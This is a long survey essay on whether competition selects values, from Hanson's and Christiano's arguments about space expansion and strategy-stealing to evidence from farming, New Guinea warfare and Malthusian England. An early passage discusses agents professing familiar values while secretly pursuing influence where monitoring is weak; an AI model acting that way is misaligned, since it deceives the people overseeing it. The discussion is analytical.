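Hanson later partly changed his mind. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose main job is to make a good impression on the agent's behalf. It may be useful for an agent to know, somewhere inside, that it wants long-term influence, but it is much less useful to announce this. By professing values, an agent also shows potential allies which group it belongs to and what that group holds sacred. Since groups differ, their members would profess different values even if they all wanted influence underneath. Hanson concludes that we should expect to see values closer to present human ones than he had thought.

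Agents that profess familiar values would not necessarily make the future better. If nobody can check, an agent can profess compassion and still consume everything it can reach. Hanson notes, however, that the gap between what an agent professes and what it does has to shrink as others become better able to monitor its decisions, because they will accuse it of hypocrisy. If allies could inspect an agent's reasoning directly, the easiest way to appear trustworthy might be to be trustworthy. Professed values would then restrain how agents compete, at least among those who need allies, but would do little to restrain a colonist at the edge of settlement with no neighbours.

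### Which values a space race would select

Jim Buhler, who has written a series of essays on the values of powerful civilisations, argues that some values encourage expansion more than others, so we should expect those values to be more common among whoever controls the most resources. He considers this almost trivially true and thinks the real question is how strong the effect is.

Buhler separates selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. A civilisation that fixes its values early stops selection within it, leaving only competition with other civilisations. If selection within a civilisation does go ahead, he expects it to be the stronger of the two. To help see why, suppose one group expands at 99% of the speed of light and another at 98%. If they start in separate, empty regions, the slower group ends up with about 97% as much space as the faster one. If they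 set out from the same star in the same direction, the slower group gets only what the faster one leaves behind.

The speed of light also limits how much selection can favour expansionist values. One reader of Buhler's essays pointed out that if good engines are easy to build, even a mildly expansionist civilisation will travel at almost light speed, and a fanatical one can hardly go faster. Another reader thought that selection within our own civilisation is fairly weak so far, since the people competing to control advanced AI seem more eager for power than average, but not drastically more. Buhler replied that the race for space, which would select most strongly, hasn't started yet.

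His most specific prediction is that concern about suffering would do badly. An agent that mainly wants to prevent suffering gains little from filling new systems with activity, and it may refuse to use methods that cause suffering even when they are the fastest. If there are many routes to advanced technology, it can take a harmless one and arrive at about the same time as its rivals. But it will fall behind rivals that don't care about suffering if the only route, or by far the fastest, requires creating minds that suffer.

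## Can agents with other aims copy the winning strategy?

In Hanson's space race, a colony that devotes a tenth of its resources to art falls behind colonies that put everything into launches. But the colony could postpone the art. An agent that cares what the universe will be like in a billion years can expand as fast as a pure expander now, then use what it has gained once there is nothing left to claim. If this works, competition determines how agents behave during the expansion but not what they finally do with their resources.

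### Spending later

In 2012, Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy people, and the other only wants to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thought they would do almost equally well, because the first could travel at nearly full speed until it reached the most distant galaxies within its range, and only then start creating happy people.

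Its probes would differ from the expander's only in carrying an instruction about what to do at the end. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI system, star charts and vast technical knowledge, so Shulman supposed that the instruction would add about one part in a billion to its data. Since most of a probe's mass would be engines, fuel and machinery, he guessed that the extra data might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the random delays caused by meteorites and uneven gaps between stars. Its builders wouldn't have to decide everything in advance, since the probe could carry an order to obey later messages.

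In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, because after a trillion trillion light-years the slower probes would be a trillion light-years behind. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after a few billion light-years. The civilisation that wants happy people would burn whole star systems for extra speed as long as this gained more than it used up. It would stop burning them well before the last systems, when there was little left to reach.

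One reader replied that this plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader asked who would pay for probes that make strangers happy. Shulman thought pure expanders would have more trouble finding backers, since a first launch takes an enormous effort and few people would support a machine that only makes more of itself.

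### Why selfishness has done well so far

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued that in competition generally, people have to survive, gather resources and defend themselves to bring about whatever they want for the distant future. He therefore denied that evolution favours selfishness as such, and expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

History doesn't seem to support him, and he offers two explanations. First, animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives that led their ancestors to multiply, so natural selection had to work on those drives. Similarly, organisations that value growth for its own sake expand easily, while others struggle to expand without compromising their values. Second, people can't copy their values into their children. A foundation has the same difficulty because it must hire staff from the general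 population, and their values gradually replace its founder's. An AI system that could plan over centuries and copy itself exactly would have neither problem.

Selection would still favour patience, so Christiano asks what people want apart from their short-term interests. He thinks their long-term wishes are close to the morality they profess. He guesses that if people bargained successfully over the future, the result might be ten times worse than a future shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

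This guess is less secure than his point about selection, since religious and political fanatics can also care intensely about the distant future. A commenter on *Why might the future be good?* also noted that the argument relies on people building AI systems with stable, altruistic aims before much more evolution takes place, and on those systems being able to survive among less scrupulous rivals. Christiano replied that his claim was about the long term and that the short term might be different.

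Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that people who are content to pursue their present values with their present resources must accept a declining share of influence. Christiano could agree, because his altruists are not content to do that. But waiting has a moral downside. Hanson gives the example of someone who builds a useful bridge for everyone, even though doing so reduces their own long-term reproduction. An altruist who strictly followed the winning strategy would not build the bridge until the competition was over, unless its users gave enough in return.

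### The strategy-stealing assumption

The name comes from the mathematics of games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player in such a game had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if playing second, and also win. The players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to competition between humans and AI systems that don't share their aims. He assumed that a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent of any strategy such systems could use to gain long-run influence. If humans began with 99% of the world's resources, they could then expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

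Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* supports a simple version of this. Her games have interchangeable players and a fixed total to divide. If three quarters of the players form one coalition and the rest form another, the larger coalition can split into three groups that each copy the smaller coalition's strategy. By symmetry, each of the four groups expects a quarter of the total, so the larger coalition expects three quarters.

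Minorities have no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, players choose among many actions, and those who choose the most popular action take everything. If a bare majority secretly agrees on one of 100 actions, chosen at random, each outsider has a 1% chance of guessing it. The outsiders, who are almost half the players, can then expect no more than 1% of the total between them. Altruists who start as a minority could therefore lose nearly everything even if they can copy any strategy they see.

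Real contests can also destroy the thing that both sides want. An online critic of the assumption illustrates this with a game between a cautious side and a reckless one. Both value their own victory at 3. The reckless side values every other outcome at 0, but the cautious side values its rival's victory at 2 because it would much rather lose than see both sides ruined. Each side in turn, starting with the cautious one, may take a gamble that has a 60% chance of winning the contest and a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither gambles, each has an even chance of winning.

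The reckless side would gamble if it had the chance, since a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. The cautious side foresees this and surrenders, because surrendering is worth 2 to it, while gambling first is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. It could take the same gamble as its rival, but it has more to lose from a disaster.

A defender of the assumption replied that agents who care mostly about resources in the very long run compete for a nearly fixed total if they can build AI systems that reliably share their aims. He allowed for a few exceptions, including physical catastrophes that one party could cause alone.

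### How a handicap adds up

An agent that can't postpone all its aims gives up a share *c* of its growth to serve them. While a rival doubles in size *N* times, the agent doubles only (1 − *c*)*N* times, so its size relative to the rival falls to 2^(−*cN*) of what it was.

Humans now use about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Human power use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output.

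| Value cost | Relative size after 44 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 0.00002% |

An agent can survive a 1% disadvantage over this range, but a 10% disadvantage is nearly fatal. Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion would make no noticeable difference.

The formula assumes that the agent gives up the same share of its growth at every stage. A fixed commitment reduces its final size far less. If the agent permanently sets aside a tenth of its starting resources to support a fixed number of people, the other nine tenths can grow at full speed. It ends up about 90% as large as a rival that set nothing aside, rather than 4.7%.

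Doubling also can't continue for long beyond a single star. Once an agent has filled the nearest systems, it can only grow by moving outwards, and because nothing travels faster than light, the volume it holds can increase at most with the cube of time. If two agents set out in opposite directions and one is 10% slower, the slower one still ends up with about 73% (0.9³) as much space as the other. If they set out in the same direction, the slower one may find that the faster one has already taken everything.

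An agent that uses 10% of its resources for other aims need not be 10% slower, though. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy for less than 1% more speed. An agent can therefore keep back a fair amount of energy for other aims and still travel almost as fast as a pure expander, which keeps back none. The pure expander could instead use its extra energy to send more ships, but it is unclear how much it would gain.

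Continued conflict makes a small handicap more dangerous. If the larger force always wins a war, an agent with 74% of its rival's strength could lose everything, even though it gave up only 1% of its growth. Waiting to spend also works only if spending eventually becomes safe. If rivals can always seize whatever an agent fails to defend, it may have to keep arming forever, and an altruist that never spends anything on its aims has the same effect on the world as a pure expander.

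Shulman doubted that it would come to this, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances. An agent that feared losing a star system could also use it up quickly. That would sacrifice some of the system's value, since computers could do more with the same energy after the universe had cooled, but the agent would still get something for its long wait.

### Where copying fails

Carlsmith distinguishes an agent's aims from the labour that serves them. Parents can hire a guard to protect their children, and people who can't compete with AI workers might similarly have AI systems compete on their behalf. Making those systems faithful to their owners may be expensive. But Carlsmith argues that even if engineers removed this expense, some aims would still put their holders at a disadvantage.

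An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer strategies available than one that will do anything. It could put off enjoying art until the competition is over, but if it steals in the meantime, it has already broken its rule against stealing.

The winning strategy may also cause the harm that an agent wants to prevent, which is one reason Buhler expects concern about suffering to do badly. Opponents of tyranny would face the same problem if tyrannies grew fastest. Liberal societies have competed well over the past century, but Carlsmith warns that this period covers very few of the possible political systems.

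Vulnerable dependants are another burden. Biological humans need food and air, and an enemy could threaten them with diseases that wouldn't affect a machine. A growing agent can easily support a fixed number of people, because their needs stay the same while its resources grow. Protecting them may not be so easy, because it could take more resources as weapons improve. One supporter of the strategy-stealing assumption accepts that people might have to live in sealed bunkers with little exposure to outside ideas.

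Agents that worry about value drift have to check their successors, and over many generations this can make them lose most of their relative influence. The same worry can make them avoid learning. Some people give money to charity while young in case they later stop wanting to, and some believers avoid ideas that might weaken their faith. An AI system with similar fears might avoid new experiences. The societies that control their members' beliefs most strictly are not the most powerful ones today. This fits the idea that extreme caution about change is a competitive disadvantage, but these societies also differ in many other ways.

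Some values may also spread more easily by persuasion. A critic of Christiano's 2013 essay uses a standard equation from evolutionary game theory, in which the share *xᵢ* of each group in a population changes at the rate

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)

Here *fᵢ* is how fast the group's values spread and *f̄* is the population's average. Suppose altruists who care about the long term start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls as the fanatics take over. The rates are invented, and the critic concedes that no fanatical group is likely to stay ahead forever. Fanatics have recruited fastest in times of fear, when a simple creed and a strong group identity are most attractive. Altruists could copy the simple creed, but might then recruit people who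 believed nothing else.

An agent that stops to consider whether its methods cause suffering, or whether it has understood its own values correctly, may launch its first probes later than rivals that skip these questions. Skipping them can give a head start even to rivals who would be horrified by the results if they thought about them.

Carlsmith worries most about the pure expander, an agent that values only expansion and willingly burns what others want to save. Its rivals can't do the same everywhere without giving up what they were competing for.

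Some of these examples count less against good values than others, because bad values can also come with scruples and vulnerable dependants, and a fanatic may devote more resources than an altruist to keeping its successors loyal. Carlsmith admits that the test is somewhat unfair, since a critic can search all possible values for ones that would beat ours. In practice, good values have to survive only against the rivals that actually arise.

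### Races that agreement can end

An agreement can end an arms race but not, in Carlsmith's view, a conflict with pure expanders. A simple model from an online debate about strategy-stealing helps to show why. Two agents each own half a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each burns some of its resources in the race, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. An agent that burns *a* while its rival burns *b* finishes with

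(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If each agent chooses its best reply to the other, each burns 0.25 galaxies. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to split it without a race, they would have finished with 1 each.

Both sides would rather avoid this race, and the remedy is an agreement that each can trust the other to keep. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such agreements, because better technology may make commitments more credible and nobody wants the waste. Holding back first can also make sense if it encourages the other side to do the same.

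If one of the agents is instead a pure expander, it has no use for unburned resources and puts its whole half galaxy into the race. The other agent's best reply is to burn about 0.21 galaxies, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with about 0.59 galaxies in total. The pure expander has no reason to agree that both sides should burn less, and it will exploit the other agent's restraint. Carlsmith compares holding back against such an agent to cooperating with a leopard.

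A bargain may still be possible if the expander wants territory and doesn't care about burning things for its own sake. The other agent could offer it 72% of the second galaxy, slightly more than the expander would have won by racing. The expander would also keep its half of the first galaxy. The other agent would finish with 0.78 galaxies instead of 0.59, but the expander would have 1.22 to use in the next race. The other agent would hold 39% of the remaining resources, compared with 45% if it had raced, so the bargain can save resources now but leave it in a weaker position later.

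### How much might be lost?

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require restraints on pure expanders, despite the dangers of imposing them. A commenter on his talk thought he was overestimating the threat. The commenter gave about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and estimated that doing nothing about pure expanders would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

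This estimate treats the future as almost entirely safe if defence is easier and almost entirely lost if it isn't. Defence is easy, in the commenter's sense, if whoever reaches resources first can hold them with little effort. But this protects pure expanders too. If they reached 30% of the resources first, easy defence would make that loss permanent, and the expected loss would rise from 20% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. The 20% figure therefore also relies on Shulman's claim that agents with other aims can expand at nearly the same speed. The commenter also acknowledged that defence might take a lot of resources, because the most efficient structures in space may be unable to move fast enough to dodge an attack.

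The figure also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The same commenter thought it perhaps 40% likely that some future agent could trigger it. If so, an agent with very few resources might be able to destroy everyone else's, however well they had defended their territory or copied the winning strategy.

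## Has competition between societies selected their values?

Human societies have copied their rivals' strategies for thousands of years, and some that failed to do so have disappeared. Their history is the longest available record of competition between groups with different values, but it shows much more clearly which techniques spread than which values did.

### How farming spread

In Assadi's account, farming spread because farmers outnumbered foragers and took their land, even though early farmers were often less healthy. Skeletons support the claim about health, since those of early farmers are often shorter than those of earlier foragers, with more decayed teeth and more signs of infection and poor nutrition. The real gap may be smaller, because some of these marks form only in people who survive an illness for a while, and those who die quickly leave healthy-looking bones.

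Genes can show whether farmers replaced foragers or foragers took up farming. Assadi calls his account "at least a plausible interpretation" of results such as those from Robert Sokal and colleagues' 1991 study of modern Europeans' genes. Ancient DNA has since strengthened the case that farmers largely replaced foragers in Europe, where the first farmers descended mostly from people who had come from Anatolia. But Anatolia's own first farmers descended mostly from local foragers, who had therefore taken up farming themselves.

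Farmers also competed with one another. Some time after farming spread, the diversity of the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, fell sharply. *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups* attributes this to competition between groups whose men all descended from the same male ancestor. When such a group died out, so did its male line. Where groups traced descent through women, even intense warfare might have left little trace in the Y chromosome, so genes are an incomplete record of how often groups disappeared.

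We can also learn very little about values from them. Migrating farmers brought their language, gods and marriage rules as well as their seeds, and all of these could spread if the crops did well. A belief could become common in this way without helping anyone grow food or win a fight.

### How fast groups died out in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea to measure how quickly competition can spread a custom. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans died out in each 25-year generation. Across the island's peoples, they found rates from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%, according to the historian and modeller Peter Turchin in *The New Guinea Puzzle*.

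Suppose that clans with a certain custom never die out, that clans without it die out at the median rate, and that surviving clans split to fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it is then multiplied by 1/0.833, or 1.2, in each generation. The custom takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10% of clans to 90%. If the custom only halves the risk of dying out, this takes about 1,150 years. Soltis and colleagues likewise estimated that a single custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Elimination at this rate could have contributed to the slow growth of states, but it can't explain institutions that spread within a century.

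Selection may be even slower than these figures imply. When a clan dies out, it has usually lost a war and its members have gone to live with relatives in other clans, so most of them survive and may bring their customs along. Clans that fight each other also tend to speak the same language and share much of their culture, so selection has little difference to act on. Turchin infers from the survival of more than 1,000 languages on the island that whole language groups rarely vanish.

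He attributes this to the terrain, because mountains and dense forest keep wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, speakers of Iranian languages spread across thousands of kilometres, followed by speakers of Turkic and Mongolic languages and finally by Russians. The number of people killed in war is therefore a poor measure of how strongly war selects between cultures. By one estimate, 35% of Mae Enga men died of causes related to war, yet the fighting did little to make one culture more common than another.

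### Simulating three thousand years of war

Turchin thinks larger-scale warfare drove the growth of states. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, tested this with a simulation of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They divided the map into cells, recording each cell's elevation and whether it had agriculture. All the farming regions began alike, with few "ultrasocial" traits, meaning institutions that benefit a society but burden smaller groups within it. Horse-based military technology started on the steppe and spread outwards.

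States in the model attacked their neighbours, and those that were larger or had more ultrasocial traits won more often. A conquered region could take on the victor's traits in place of its own. The traits had disadvantages that would have kept them rare without war, but they spread where fighting was most intense, and large states formed there. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in how long large states actually occupied each region during the period.

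Russell Thomas (2014) objected in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?* that nothing in the simulation ties its variables to their names. The "ultrasocial traits" could be any resources that make a state powerful, and the "warfare" could be migration or colonisation. Turchin and his co-authors replied that their traits, unlike ordinary resources, are a disadvantage at lower levels, and that their battles depend on relative power. Thomas also criticised the simulation for using elevation to represent how easily a region could be defended. He suspected that this kept large states off the high plateaus of Central Asia, and that the model would have fit less well with a measure of ruggedness instead.

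Thomas wanted a comparison with a simpler model, in which complex societies spread from Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and northern China along trade routes and fertile land, without warfare. Turchin answered that his model did not take the locations of the first civilisations as an input. Several of the early centres emerged in it from geography and military technology, whereas Thomas's alternative would start with them in place. This is a fair reply, but a comparison with a rival model is still needed.

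In James Bennett's simulation, warriors expand their state until rivals or the difficulty of supplying distant troops stops them. As the warriors multiply, they begin to fight over the limited spoils, and civil war splits the state. Each half then has its own centre, from which it can reach land that was too far away before, so states spread partly by breaking up. An early version accounted for 60% of the variation in where large states existed, almost as much as Turchin's model. Bennett (2022) explains in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* that the model treats every state as equally competent apart from its military efficiency, which in the early version doubled everywhere at once.

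It is hard to infer selection from the map, because a model in which better institutions win and a model in which no state has better institutions fit it about equally well. Bennett found other faults in Turchin's simulation, including thousands of tiny, short-lived states that never existed and no sharp increase in state size after 600 BCE. An early version of Bennett's own simulation also failed to produce several of the largest empires.

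Later statistical studies do suggest that war played a role. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) found that large states were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was closer. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* tested 17 possible causes and found most support for more productive farming combined with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. The findings are not fully independent, since the same researchers did much of the work. A review of the field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use the same historical database.

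If war between societies did select values, it probably didn't favour plain selfishness. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich's *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2003) develops Darwin's suggestion that a tribe whose members were loyal, obedient, brave and sympathetic to one another would defeat most others. Such a tribe need not sympathise with outsiders. Richerson and colleagues also note that societies with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions. Competition may therefore have several stable outcomes, and which one a society reaches may depend on accidents of its history.

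### Elimination, imitation and choice

A custom can spread by elimination, when rivals destroy the societies that lack it; by imitation, when societies copy a successful neighbour; or by choice, when people want to live that way. All three can leave the custom in the same places, but they have different implications for values.

Elimination spreads whatever helped the winners, along with everything else they happened to believe, even if nobody understands why they won. Imitation is much faster, because a custom can cross a border within a few years, but imitators are selective. In a study of religious blending, Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) point out that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, and that competition between groups may not explain which ones.

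Late nineteenth-century Japan adopted European methods of war, law and industry but kept its emperor, which resembles the strategy-stealing that Christiano described. But methods and aims are hard to separate completely. A conscript army works better if the soldiers can read and feel loyal to the nation, so a government that copies the army may have to change what its people learn and care about.

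Choice is easiest to recognise when a society keeps a custom that weakens it, and hardest when the society is under threat. A band of foragers that took up farming after farmers had occupied its hunting grounds did make a choice, but competition had removed the option it would have preferred. Assadi's test for an evolutionary future works well in this case because it depends on what people would have chosen before the competition began.

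Conquest has permanently eliminated few states since 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, but a coalition reversed Iraq's annexation of Kuwait within months, and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up without a foreign conqueror. Assadi accepts that "choice and mimicry" seem more important in the modern world than selection through unequal growth.

Imitation can still act as selection if governments copy whatever institutions made their neighbours rich or powerful. When communist governments fell in Eastern Europe in 1989, their successors adopted markets and competitive elections partly because Western countries were richer. Many citizens also wanted political freedom for its own sake, and nobody can say exactly how much each motive contributed. War had already reduced the range of models to copy. The Allied victory in 1945 discredited fascism, and the occupying powers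 pushed West Germany and Japan towards democratic constitutions.

### Will democracy outlast the conditions that favoured it?

Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, asks in his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* whether the spread of democracy will last. Between the rise of farming and the nineteenth century, few people lived under democratic governments. Democracy then spread as countries industrialised, and Garfinkel thinks the two were probably connected. An industrial economy depends on large numbers of educated workers, who can organise and whose cooperation the government needs. If machines did most of the work and policing, rulers would need that cooperation much less, and liberal institutions might decline as the conditions that had favoured them disappeared.

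If industry strengthens citizens against their rulers within each country, democracy could spread without competition between countries. The link between industry and democracy is therefore weak evidence for selection, though still a reason to doubt that democracy is permanent.

One reply is that institutions can survive for centuries after they stop being advantageous, or even if they never were. Assadi mentions world religions and long-lived constitutions, and quotes John Adams's 1787 prediction that American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". Citizens who have come to value democracy for its own sake may defend it even if it makes their country poorer or weaker.

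But a few centuries is little time for selection to act when states rarely disappear. Suppose half of all states have a harmful institution, and 1% of those states disappear in each 25-year generation. States without it never disappear, and new states copy the survivors at random. After 250 years, the institution's share has fallen only from 50% to about 47.5%. Historians might reasonably conclude from its survival over ten generations that it did no harm.

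Selection may also be hard to see because, as Assadi argues, technology now changes too quickly for selection to run to completion. At the median rate of clan extinction in New Guinea, a custom that protected clans completely would grow from 10% to only about 19% in a century. If new technology then made another custom more useful, the first might never become dominant. The variety we see today could therefore persist because conditions keep changing, and it might not survive a long period of stable conditions.

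Some selection continues during rapid change, though. It should favour societies that adopt new techniques quickly, whatever those techniques are, and a willingness to learn from foreigners is partly a matter of values.

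## Did the pre-industrial economy hold societies in a Malthusian trap?

Before about 1800, technology changed far more slowly than it does now, and most people lived roughly as poorly as their ancestors had thousands of years earlier. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus explained this by arguing that population grows until it has used up any gain in output. If he was right, population pressure held societies at a standard of living that nobody had chosen. That pressure could also have affected which values spread, since some families left many more descendants than others.

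### How the trap works

In Malthus's model, people have more children and live longer when they are richer, and they become poorer as more of them share the same land. Let *y* be average income, and suppose that each year a society has 20 + 10*y* births and 50 − 10*y* deaths per thousand people. At an income of 1.5, births and deaths are both 35 and the population is steady. At 1.8, there are 38 births and 32 deaths, so the population grows by 0.6% a year and income falls. At 1.2, deaths exceed births by the same amount, and income rises as the population shrinks.

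Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, write income per worker as

*y* = (*AX*/*L*)^α

where *A* is the level of technology, *X* the amount of land and *L* the number of workers. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when a shortage of land does more harm. Take it to be one half. If better farming methods double *A*, income jumps from 1.5 to about 2.1. Births then exceed deaths by about 12 per thousand, and the population grows until it has doubled too. By then income is back at 1.5, so the society has twice as many people and they are no richer than before. Economists call this resting point a Malthusian equilibrium.

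Technology doesn't affect the equilibrium income, but customs do. Suppose people start to marry later, which cuts births by 4 per thousand at every level of income. Births and deaths now balance at an income of 1.7, where both are 33 per thousand. People are 13% richer for as long as they keep the custom.

More deaths can raise the equilibrium income. A disease that killed 4 more people per thousand each year would also raise it to 1.7, because fewer people would share the land. The economic historian Gregory Clark makes the same point about violence in *Malthus and Darwin*, a draft chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He thinks foragers probably lived as well as eighteenth-century Europeans, partly because they killed one another far more often.

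### Late marriage

By custom, women in north-western Europe married late, usually in their mid-twenties, and many never married, whereas in China and India nearly all women married, often in their teens. English couples also seem to have limited births after marrying. Nicolini (2006), in *Was Malthus Right?*, found that when English wages rose, births increased by much more than the extra marriages could explain. *Malthus in the Bedroom* reports that couples waited longer between births when living standards fell. Hunger might explain the delay among the poor, but rich couples also waited longer.

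Selection might destroy such a custom. In the example, families that ignored it would have 37 births and 33 deaths per thousand at an income of 1.7, while families that kept it would only replace themselves. If children always married at the same age as their parents had, the early marriers would grow from 10% of the population to 90% in about 1,100 years, and income would fall most of the way back to 1.5. The society would also face pressure from outside, because with α at one half it would have 22% fewer people than a neighbour with the same land and technology but no such custom, and so probably a smaller army.

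But children may follow the custom of their village rather than that of their parents. In north-western Europe a couple usually set up their own household, so they had to wait to marry until they could afford one, no matter when their parents had married. Early marriage would then bring a family more children without making early marriage more common in the next generation. A custom that reduces the number of children people have can therefore survive for a long time if it doesn't pass mainly from parent to child.

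### Technology and income before 1500

Ashraf and Galor tested the prediction that better technology increases the population but doesn't make people richer. They compared the territories of present-day countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the time since each territory adopted farming as a proxy for technology, because territories that started early still tended to have more advanced technology thousands of years later. The table gives the percentage change associated with a 1% increase in each factor, for the countries where they had income figures.

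| Year | Factor | Population density | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time since farming began | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Productivity of land | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | Time since farming began | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 1000 | Productivity of land | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | Time since farming began | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| 1500 | Productivity of land | 0.58 | 0.04 |

All the effects on density are statistically significant, but none of those on income are. Early farmers might have differed from late ones in some other way that raised their numbers. To check this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of local wild plant and animal species that people could domesticate, which influenced when farming began but should not have separately affected population thousands of years later. The estimated effect on density in 1500 was larger when measured this way.

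The results for income are less secure. They cover only 26 to 31 countries, too few to repeat the check with wild species. The estimate of 0.16 for 1500 is compatible with a true effect of zero or of about 0.4. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who had very little evidence for the year 1. If he had filled the gaps by assuming that everyone lived near subsistence, the test would partly have reflected his own assumption. He said he had not, and Ashraf and Galor's results held up in checks for this problem.

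### England after the Black Death

English records allow a closer test, because they cover one economy for six centuries. Plague reached England in 1348 and kept returning, and the population halved between 1300 and 1450. According to *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021), the real daily wage of building labourers rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, even though a 1351 law capped wages at their pre-plague level. People seem to have taken part of the gain as free time, since yearly incomes, which also depend on the number of days worked, rose by only about 70%. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

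This return is what Malthus's model predicts if productivity is constant. Bouscasse and colleagues used the years around the Black Death to estimate how far wages fall when population grows, and treated wages above the level this relationship predicts as a sign of higher productivity. They found no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

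They also found that population responded to income very slowly. A doubling of income raised population growth by 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, whereas in the invented example a doubling from 1.5 to 3 would raise it by more than 30 points. After a plague, the population would have taken 354 years to make up half its losses, or 116 years if the estimate allows for changes in days worked. The 354-year figure is especially uncertain, because the estimate behind it is compatible with population not responding to income at all. Bouscasse and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 107 years, by Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson, and 431 years, by Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills.

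With so weak a response, even modest progress can keep people well above the equilibrium for centuries. If productivity grows by a steady μ per decade, Bouscasse and colleagues show that the logarithm of the real wage settles at

μ/(αγ) + constant

where γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With their pre-industrial estimates of 0.49 for α and 0.09 for γ, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles the wage. They suggest that this could explain the long golden ages of ancient Greece, Song China and the Dutch Republic. When the growth stops, the wage drifts back, but that also takes centuries.

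Nicolini's results suggest that in England the mechanism had partly broken down well before industrialisation. He used yearly records of births, deaths, marriages and wages from 1541 to 1840, and estimated how each responded to an unexpected change in the others. Because of the length of pregnancy, births can't respond to a change in wages within the same year, and he used this to separate cause from effect. Until 1640, a typical rise in wages reduced deaths over the next ten years by a total of 17% of an average year's deaths. After 1640, it had almost no effect on deaths. A rise in wages increased births until 1740 and reduced them afterwards.

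These figures measure responses to temporary changes in wages, so they can't settle how population would have responded to a rise that lasted a century. They do show that a society can stop behaving as Malthus described and still be poor. English productivity rose between 1730 and 1800, yet real wages fell slightly. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall to rapid population growth. If Nicolini is right, higher wages were no longer causing that growth by then.

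### Did the rich spread their values?

The trap limited average income, but some people were always much richer than average, and by Malthus's reasoning they should have left more children. Clark tested this with 2,731 wills that Englishmen made between 1580 and 1640. Men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, and men who left £1,000 or more had over four. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, likewise found that the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest. Poor men might have omitted some children from their wills, but they would have been more likely to omit daughters than sons, and the wills name almost as many daughters as expected.

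There were not enough large farms and workshops for all these children, so many fell in social rank. Merchants' sons became petty traders, and craftsmen's sons became labourers. In *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark argues that they carried their parents' habits of saving, working long hours, reading and avoiding violence, and that these habits spread through English society until they helped cause the Industrial Revolution. He writes in *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe* that the process favoured "the culture, and perhaps even the genes, of those oriented towards economic success". This would be selection for patience, as in the market models, except that patient people gain descendants as well as capital.

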